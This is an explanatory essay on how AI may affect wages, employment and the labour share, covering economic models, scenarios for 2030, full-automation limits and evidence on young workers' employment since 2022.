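In this model, the income and substitution effects of a wage change cancel exactly for someone who lives on wages alone, so their hours never change. Income from shares, rent or the government has only an income effect, so it reduces work.

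In practice the income effect has been somewhat stronger than the substitution effect. Chandar notes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that people in Western countries worked around 40 percent more hours in the mid-nineteenth century than they do now. Most of the decline came from people working shorter hours rather than leaving work. In the United States, about 90 percent of households with children have had at least one working adult for decades. Labour laws also shortened the working week, so not all of the decline was workers' own choice.

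### Working less because people are richer

On a Wall Street Journal panel on AI, five members predicted net job losses, eight predicted no change and two predicted growth. The economist Bharat Chandar was one of the five, but for an unusual reason. Chandar expects the share of people aged roughly 25 to 54 who work or look for work to fall over about 50 years because AI will make many of them rich enough to stop working.

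Chandar argues that AI will make goods cheaper and raise the return on capital. If people receive part of that return, through their own investments or government payments, they will have more income without any extra reward for working. Chandar compares them to European aristocrats, who lived on rents from land and did little paid work. Today's highest earners, by contrast, work long hours because most of their income comes from wages and an extra hour pays very well.

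The share of the population with jobs would fall both in this future and in one of mass displacement, but wages would help to distinguish the two. If people stopped working because they no longer needed the money, wages would tend to rise, since employers would have to offer more to attract the remaining workers. Wages would tend to fall if people stopped because firms no longer wanted them.

Chandar writes that the forecast could be wrong if AI doesn't make the economy rich enough, if people enjoy working for its own sake, or if new products are so appealing that people keep working to afford them. Chandar also warns that the transition could be difficult even if the long run turns out well.

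The main objection is that most people may not own much of the capital. In the model, a person whose only income is a wage works 40 hours at $25 an hour and the same hours if AI pushes the wage down to $12.50, so their income halves and they gain no leisure. For them to choose not to work when the wage is $25 an hour, they would need about $87,000 a year from other sources, which would take about $1.7 million in assets at a 5 percent return.

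Chandar says the argument makes no claims about inequality, which could rise sharply even if everyone became richer. Chandar expects more people to buy capital as it becomes more valuable, and wants governments to make that easier. A reader replied that if investors see the gains coming, share prices will rise in advance and existing owners will collect most of the profit. But people who buy shares today would also gain if AI does better than investors expect. A household with no savings can't buy shares, so unless the government gives it capital or the income from capital, it would have to keep working for whatever wage it could get.

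## The whole economy: new work, shifting spending and full automation

Customers who save money on an automated product usually spend it on something else. Cars ended most of the work of stable hands, but, as Autor points out, motorists soon supported a new industry of roadside motels and fast-food restaurants. Total employment can therefore hold up even when demand for the automated product is inelastic, as long as customers spend enough of the savings on goods and services that still require human work.

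### Where the savings go

In 1967 the economist William Baumol gave the standard explanation for why so much of that spending goes to services. Productivity grows quickly in some industries and hardly at all in others. A factory worker may make four times as many chairs in an hour as a generation ago, while a haircut takes about as long as ever. Barbers' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or people would stop becoming barbers, so haircuts get more expensive relative to chairs.

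What happens to barbers' jobs depends on how readily customers swap one product for the other. Let η be the elasticity of substitution between the two products, which describes customers' choices in the way that σ describes firms' choices. If labour is the only cost,

chair makers ÷ barbers = c × (P ÷ H)^(η−1)

where P is chairs made per hour, H is haircuts given per hour and c reflects customers' tastes. Suppose 100 workers start out evenly split and P then quadruples.

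| η | Chair makers | Barbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |

Autor states that progress in fast-improving industries raises employment in slow-improving ones only if the elasticity of substitution between them is at most 1. At exactly 1, customers keep spending half their money on haircuts, so if machines replaced the chair makers altogether, the displaced workers could move into barbering. Above 1, customers shift their spending towards the cheap chairs. Everyone in the table has a job only because the formula assumes that people spend everything they earn and that chair makers can learn to cut hair.

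Rising incomes push spending in the same direction. Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 spends $10,000 on groceries, with an income elasticity of 0.5, and $10,000 on personal services, with an income elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles, its grocery bill rises to about $14,100 and its spending on services to about $28,300. Groceries fall from 20 to 14 percent of its budget and services rise from 20 to 28 percent.

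There is little sign so far that people have enough of everything, though they might eventually. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people would choose to work that little for that income, so wants seem to have grown along with incomes.

Baumol's account depends on productivity continuing to grow slowly in some industries. AI can already tutor students and answer customers' questions, work in which productivity grew slowly until recently. If machines also learn to do the work in new industries, customers' spending will move to those industries without creating many jobs for people.

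### New tasks for people

New kinds of work can also replace the old. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use "reinstatement" for the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, which counteracts displacement by automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half the rate of automated ones from 1987 to 2017.

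Automation also helps workers indirectly by making products cheaper, and this benefit depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose people do a task for $100. If a machine can do it for $95, workers lose $100 of pay and customers gain only $5 to spend on other things. If the machine costs $20, workers lose the same $100 but customers gain $80. Automation that saves little, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, can therefore harm wages more than automation that saves a lot.

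David Autor, Caroline Chin and two co-authors measured new work by comparing job titles in successive editions of the US census occupation index. This is the source of the earlier estimate that most people's job titles in 2018 did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, new titles appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office work. Since 1980 they have appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Inventions that complemented an occupation's work led to new titles, while inventions that automated its tasks slowed their arrival. They also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than before, while the boost from complementary inventions has not grown.

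These findings don't show whether AI would take the new tasks too. Much of the new work since 1980 has been professional work, which AI now does far better than earlier machines could. Chandar gives rideshare drivers and content moderators as examples of jobs that technology created, and machines already do some of both. People would keep new tasks that need a human body or presence for longer. But AI may learn other new tasks sooner than people can, as the discussion of fluid intelligence explained, so past rates of new work probably overstate how much of it people will keep.

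### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues turned these forces into a model of the American economy, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. They divide workers into two groups. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Either a person or a machine can do each instance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them.

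The three scenarios differ mainly in five assumptions about AI at the start of 2030.

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

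Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of people's previous work that AI does. In the extreme scenario this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, which is almost half of all cognitive work. The researchers also assume that displaced workers have more trouble changing occupations in the more severe scenarios.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
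| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

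In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour's 45 percent share of an economy that is 32 percent larger equals about 60 percent of the original economy. Owners of capital receive almost all of the extra output. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

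Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6 percent. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

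Several simplifications affect the model's results. The cognitive group includes nurses and teachers, whose jobs partly depend on a person being there, so the model may overstate how many workers AI could displace. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the 33.6 percent gain for other workers looks optimistic. Those workers include taxi drivers, who already compete with driverless cars. In a recession, laid-off workers cut their spending enough that other people lose their jobs too, but this doesn't happen in the model. And anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns its full wage, although displaced workers who change occupation usually lose pay.

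### Pay depends on how fast firms can add machines

The model is especially useful for separating the effects of different elasticities. In its approximate form, the average wage follows

change in wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × (change in the rental price of machines)

where m is the share of tasks AI affects, d is how often firms use it for them, and a is the productivity gain, in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, m × d × a is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 5.4 percent. If firms could get as many machines as they wanted at a constant price, the average wage would rise by that full amount. The elasticity of substitution (σ) and the number of displaced workers do not appear in the formula at all. They affect the average wage only by changing how much firms will pay to rent machines.

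In practice, a rush for data centres and equipment raises their price, and their owners take part of the gain. In the substantial scenario, the rental price rises by about 4.5 percent, which removes about 3 percentage points from the wage gain. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the stock of machines and buildings grows when its rental price rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 3 but also try other values.

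| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The same technology can therefore raise or lower the average wage, depending on how quickly firms can add machines. But the labour share falls well below 60 percent in every row, because most of the fall comes from tasks moving to machines. In the substantial scenario, automation removes about 9 percent of people's tasks and new tasks replace a quarter of those. This net loss of tasks would by itself cut the labour share by about 6.75 percent.

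The value of σ changes that figure in two ways. When σ is 0.5, firms don't buy enough extra of the cheaper automated tasks to keep up those tasks' share of spending, so about 2 percent flows back to the tasks people still do. Machines also become more expensive to rent, and firms can't easily avoid the higher price at this σ, which costs workers about 1.5 percent. The net fall is about 6 percent, from 60 to 56. If σ were above 1, cheaper automated tasks would take a growing share of spending, and the first effect would hurt workers instead of helping them.

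A low σ also forces some workers out of jobs that AI only speeds up. Under Bessen's rule, if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, firms need about 5 percent fewer people for a task that AI makes 10 percent cheaper.

Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs also depends on how quickly wages adjust. The main results assume that the wage closes half of the gap to its market level each year. If it adjusted at once, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it closed a tenth of the gap each year, pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. Economists disagree about how fast wages adjust, so the prediction that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed is much less certain than the prediction that demand for their work would fall.

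### When machines can do every task

All three scenarios stop in 2030 and leave people plenty of work that machines cannot do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if no such work remains. He assumes that computers, controlling robots where necessary, can do any work given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

As in the earlier example of reports and translations, comparative advantage still leaves work for people, but that work is worth only the compute it saves. Restrepo derives the consequences for the whole economy. He separates work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts.

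One might expect AI to specialise in some of the essential work and leave the rest to people. But the number of people is limited, so their part would soon hold everything else back, and it would pay to use some compute there as well. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of essential work, alongside any people who still do it. Once that happens, and if all work is essential, output is

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

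where Q is the amount of compute, H is hours of human work, c is the compute needed to do one hour's human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. An extra hour of work adds A × c to output, so that is the wage. Suppose A is $1, c is 50, and people work 100 hours.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 45,000 | $50,000 | $50 | 10% |
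| 495,000 | $500,000 | $50 | 1% |

The wage stays at $50 while the rest of the economy grows, so the labour share falls towards zero even though nobody's pay is cut. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises A and wages can keep rising, but the labour share still falls towards zero. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

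Restrepo also covers work in which people value a human provider. He assumes that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person, for example through an AI therapist that has complete information about the patient and is always available. If some customers would refuse a machine however good it was, his limit on wages would not apply to that work. The relational sector that Imas describes would then be an exception, provided customers kept spending a large share of their income on it.

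The path to this limit could be smooth or rough, depending on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually as it gets cheaper, and workers move to the remaining tasks. If compute is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate some tasks, each breakthrough can displace workers all at once. Workers may earn very high wages for a while in the tasks not yet automated, then see their pay drop suddenly when machines take over the last of them, as in the O-ring example.

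### The comparison with horses

The wage in the formula is positive, but it may not be enough to live on. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to farm horses. Comparative advantage applied to horses too, since tractors must have been better at some jobs than at others. Farmers got rid of most of their horses anyway, because the work the horses could still do was worth less than the cost of their feed and pasture.

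Restrepo argues that AI cannot push workers' total pay below its old level if competition makes the economy efficient, although some workers can lose. Suppose a small, representative group of workers set up its own economy without AI and went on producing as before. They would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than their pay in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient.

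The earlier example shows why. An hour of human work earned only ten cents, but a report also cost ten cents, so the hour still bought one report, as it had before computers.

The argument fails if people need something scarce that machines also use. A worker who lives on bread needs farmland, and if data centres and solar panels bid up the price of land, an hour's pay may buy just as many reports but less bread. Something similar happened to horses, because farmers had better uses for pasture. Restrepo accepts the problem but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 percent and see few signs of a rise, though they expect it to climb eventually if robot factories fill the planet. So land doesn't look like an immediate threat to wages, but Restrepo's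 proof doesn't rule it out.

Employing people also uses resources that the formula ignores. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the common analogy that people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Ants could do useful work for us, but we don't hire them, partly because we cannot explain what we want. If instructing a person and checking the result used more compute than having AI do the work, nobody would hire that person at any wage.

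The comparison with horses is much weaker for income. Horses lived on what their labour was worth to their owners, but people can own machines, receive benefits and vote for governments that tax machine owners.

### Whether the labour share goes to zero

Philip Trammell, the economist who doubted that the rich will spend ever more on human performers, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, take up this question of ownership, starting from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can operate the other machines, accumulating capital would no longer have these effects.

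The table below uses the constant-elasticity formula from the discussion of σ, starting from a labour share of 60 percent. The stock of machines grows while technology and the number of workers stay fixed.

| σ | Labour share, 10 times as many machines | Labour share, 1,000 times as many | Wage, 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.9% | 2.8 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 16 times as high |
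| 2 | 32% | 4.5% | 13 times as high |
| Infinite | 13% | 0.1% | Unchanged |

As before, σ determines whether the labour share rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on how many machines people build. Wages do not fall in any row. At a σ of 2, workers become far richer even though their share of income falls almost to zero. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages may be very high even under full automation.

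Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that σ may rise above 1 but argues that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. For it to do so, investors would have to keep adding machines without limit, and they will do that only if each new machine always earns enough to replace worn-out machines and reward investors for saving.

Suppose the income from an extra dollar of machines never falls below 25 cents a year, however many there are. If machines lose 10 percent of their value each year and savers want a 5 percent return, investors need only 15 cents, so they never stop adding machines. But fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. Research that Trammell and Patel cite found that the specialised chips used for AI lose about 30 percent of their value a year. Investors would then need 35 cents and would eventually stop adding machines. If σ were 2, the labour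 share would settle at about 29 percent, half of today's level, rather than falling towards zero.

This is a strong objection to treating the extreme outcome as inevitable. But progress also makes each dollar of machines more productive, which would raise the 25-cent figure, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. Albrecht also argues that labour would become worthless if machines and workers were perfect substitutes. The formula does not imply this, because the wage does not change in the last row of the table.

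The labour share matters because few people own much capital. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Without redistribution, they argue, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. They propose a steep global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, and admit that it would slow growth and be hard for governments to coordinate.

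Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers during the transition. His objection is reasonable where σ is finite, because extra machines then raise wages. A tax that discouraged investment would hold wages down and hurt workers unless the government passed enough of the revenue on to them. The objection is much weaker in Restrepo's limit, where an hour of work earns A × c however much compute exists, so slower investment would reduce wages only if it also slowed research.

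## Employment since generative AI arrived

The scenarios for 2030 depend on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and replace workers with it. Payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They show no general loss of jobs. However, fewer young people are entering the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

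### Total employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, revised August 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which serves firms with more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff, from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. The sample excludes firms that closed, so these figures overstate growth, but mass displacement in exposed jobs would still show up.

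The Budget Lab at Yale's October 2026 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. An analysis by the think tank Brookings found that the mix had changed over the past three years about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is weak evidence about AI's eventual effect, since computers took decades to reduce middle-paid work.

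Many firms also use AI lightly. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but mainly in support functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a French Treasury note, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs, because adoption is still modest and too little time has passed.

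### Young workers in exposed jobs

Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimate that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

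By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The 16 percent in the 2025 version of the study came from a model that also adjusted for changes at each firm, so it isn't comparable with the 19 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

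The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs may also contribute, since a study of unemployment claims in California found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to compare how often Claude does tasks for people in each occupation with how often it helps people do them. In occupations where doing tasks for people was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 points lower, and the link weakened steadily with age. Where Claude more often helped people do tasks, there was no such decline among young workers, and employment grew slightly faster among workers over 40.

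Generative AI may have hurt young workers more than older ones because it has learned what textbooks and written procedures teach, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the slower growth for young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, so something else that affected graduates may explain it.

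Government records show a similar gap. Tucker (2026), in a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries more and less exposed to AI within states. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports Tucker's main result as a relative fall of 12.4 percent in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds up to the second quarter of 2025. Tucker found that slower hiring caused the fall.

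### Other countries

*AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports that employment of people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations while total employment is stable. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

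Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general problem.

The Danish evidence is the strongest against a large effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, but they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Young people's employment has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen note that the decline is no larger at workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots. If AI were the cause, the decline should be larger there.

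### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms avoids the problem that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. A company that is doing well may be more likely both to adopt AI and to hire, so they compared the foreign affiliates of adopters with similar affiliates of other companies. Conditions in an affiliate's country are less likely to have caused its parent's decision to adopt AI.

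According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7 percent over five years and junior employment fell by 3 percent. The junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points, mostly because senior employment grew.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model to split such changes into two parts. Through the productivity effect, AI makes a firm more efficient, so the firm grows and its demand for every kind of worker rises by the same proportion. The change in task content differs between groups, because AI may take over juniors' tasks while adding to what seniors do.

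If the productivity effect were 2 percent, changes in task content would have raised senior employment by 4.7 percent and cut junior employment by 5 percent. If it were 5 percent, the figures would be 1.7 percent and 8 percent. The gap between the groups is 9.7 points in both cases, so employment figures alone cannot separate the productivity effect from the effect of task changes, and the split depends on the rest of the model. Chandar and Klein Teeselink find modest productivity gains but call that evidence only suggestive.

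Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used US résumé data covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to build generative AI into its business. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Evidence on programmers is mixed. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior staff in code-heavy roles, while a study by Baird and colleagues linked Copilot to more entry-level hiring.

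A fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI does not necessarily mean fewer junior jobs in the economy, because other firms may hire the same people. Stevens gives a similar warning about the firms that replaced freelancers with AI.

### Rival explanations for the youth gap

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the rate rises explain the data better than AI does. They found that job postings in exposed occupations had been falling since spring 2022. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), they also found that postings for junior and senior roles in these occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings would be expected to fall more steeply.

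The parallel fall in postings is compatible with the payroll evidence. If employers hire a fifth fewer people at every level, most experienced staff keep their jobs, but the number of 22-year-olds employed soon drops because nearly all of them are new recruits. Any general slowdown in hiring would therefore reduce employment among the young first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

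They also tested several explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. For firms with records back to 2018, the table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Relative fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
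| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to rates than jobs such as construction, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect on technology companies that relied on cheap borrowing. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in the government records to monetary policy.

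Adjusting for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and the 8.0 points that remain after all three adjustments are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schools and universities taught badly during the pandemic, so employers may have found recent graduates less prepared. But AI is best at the knowledge that formal education provides, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

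Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms barely changes the result, but other employers of office workers may have over-hired too. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by the time ChatGPT appeared. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which came afterwards. But the decline began before ChatGPT, and whatever caused it then could have continued to do so.

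In a separate 2026 paper, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines among young workers during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Employers may cut entry-level office hiring whenever business weakens. The comparison is imperfect, because employers were cutting jobs across the economy in both recessions, whereas total employment has grown since 2022. Still, a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs is not in itself evidence that AI is the cause.

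The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The youth gap therefore looks real in private office work, but 19 percent is probably too high for the whole economy.

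AI probably explains some of what remains. Interest rates and over-hiring do not obviously explain why young workers lost most where people use AI to do a task outright, or why adopting firms shifted towards senior staff. The fall in job postings that Borri and colleagues found at exposed firms, mostly for non-senior roles, also appears across industries and regions. However, Danish workplaces that encourage AI use show no extra decline. Chief executives also have a motive to blame AI for job cuts because, according to Brookings, that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people.

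### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Several studies, including the Budget Lab's, find no difference in employment between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. This is reassuring only if AI could already have caused a detectable difference. Meng and Chen calculate how much displacement is consistent with these results.

They start from surveys of American workers aged 18 to 64. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, these workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent. An hour of AI use therefore saved about a third of an hour. They then assume that employment in each occupation responds as follows:

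change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

Here q is roughly the percentage by which employment falls for each percentage point of work time done with AI. If firms used all the time saved to cut jobs, q would equal the time saved per hour of AI use, which is 0.36 for the dates in the Budget Lab comparison. For example, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work time with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

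Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab comparison using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than in the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more.

Their figures imply that the exposed group did roughly 13 percentage points more of its work with AI. If all the saved time had become lost jobs, the group's employment would have fallen behind by 13 × 0.36, or about 4.7 percent, which is just inside the interval. The largest loss in the interval, 5.0 percent, corresponds to a q of 0.39. The survey results are therefore consistent with all the saved time becoming lost jobs, and also with no job loss at all.

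The margin is narrow. One variant, which removes an earlier trend, seemed to exclude full conversion with 499 random resamplings of the data but not with nearly 2 million. A similar comparison based on Chandar's earlier work gives a q of up to 0.45, while full conversion corresponds to 0.35. A third comparison, covering 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025, could exclude full conversion only if its margin of error were 51 to 64 percent smaller.

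These bounds depend on several assumptions:

- Every occupation loses the same percentage of jobs for each percentage point of AI time.
- The time workers spend with AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays the same, and nothing else makes exposed jobs grow faster or slower.
- Displaced workers do not move into the comparison group, which would make the gap look larger.
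- The people in the time-use surveys are comparable to those in the employment data.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their assumption about AI time is especially doubtful, because across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI time rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they assume. If the same holds between individual occupations, exposed workers use AI only a little more than others, and a q of about 1.7 would be consistent with the data.

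If employers had turned all the time workers report saving into job cuts, the loss so far would still have been small, at no more than 2.2 percent of working hours, or about one job in 45. Actual job losses could be higher, because if a company replaces a whole call centre with software, no remaining worker reports any time saved.

The Danish data are more informative, because researchers can compare workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't. Meng and Chen calculate that the share of staff who use chatbots is about 35 percentage points higher at encouraging workplaces. If each user saves 3 percent of their time, the additional users save about 1 percent of all working time there. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates are consistent with a fall of up to 0.33 percentage points in the early-career share of staff at these workplaces. If the number of older workers stayed the same,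 that would be a loss of about 0.36 percent of jobs, so at most about a third of the saved time became lost jobs. This assumes that the additional users save as much time as the average user.

### What the studies can measure

In the formula for product demand, the change in employment equals the machines' share of costs, times (ε − σ), times the fall in the machines' price. Most of these studies observe only the employment change. Stable employment in an occupation may mean that AI replaces few people and customers buy little more, or that AI replaces many people and extra sales make up for it. To tell which, researchers would need to know how far the cost of AI's work and the prices customers pay have fallen.

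| Evidence | Substitution (σ) | Product demand (ε) | Labour supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Not separated from ε | Not separated from σ | Only if pay is free to fall |
| Tucker and the Budget Lab | Not separated from ε | Not separated from σ | Not measured |
| German, French and Canadian studies | Not separated from ε | Not separated from σ | Not measured |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Direction, from task content | Direction, from the productivity effect | Not measured |
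| Humlum and Vestergaard | Not separated from ε | Not separated from σ | Not measurable without a change in demand for workers |
| Meng and Chen | Combined in q | Combined in q | Combined in q |

The 41-country study comes closest to separating substitution from demand. Its productivity effect partly reflects how much more customers buy from a firm that adopts AI. But a firm can take some of those sales from its rivals, so the effect is probably smaller for an entire industry.

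In the earlier formulas, the elasticity of labour supply equals the percentage fall in employment divided by the percentage fall in the wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 percent gap in young people's employment but little difference in base pay, even among new recruits. Taken literally, this means that young people move to other work very easily. More likely, employers are slow to cut pay and hire fewer people instead, in which case the formula does not apply. Some of the adjustment could also be in bonuses and shares, which base pay leaves out.

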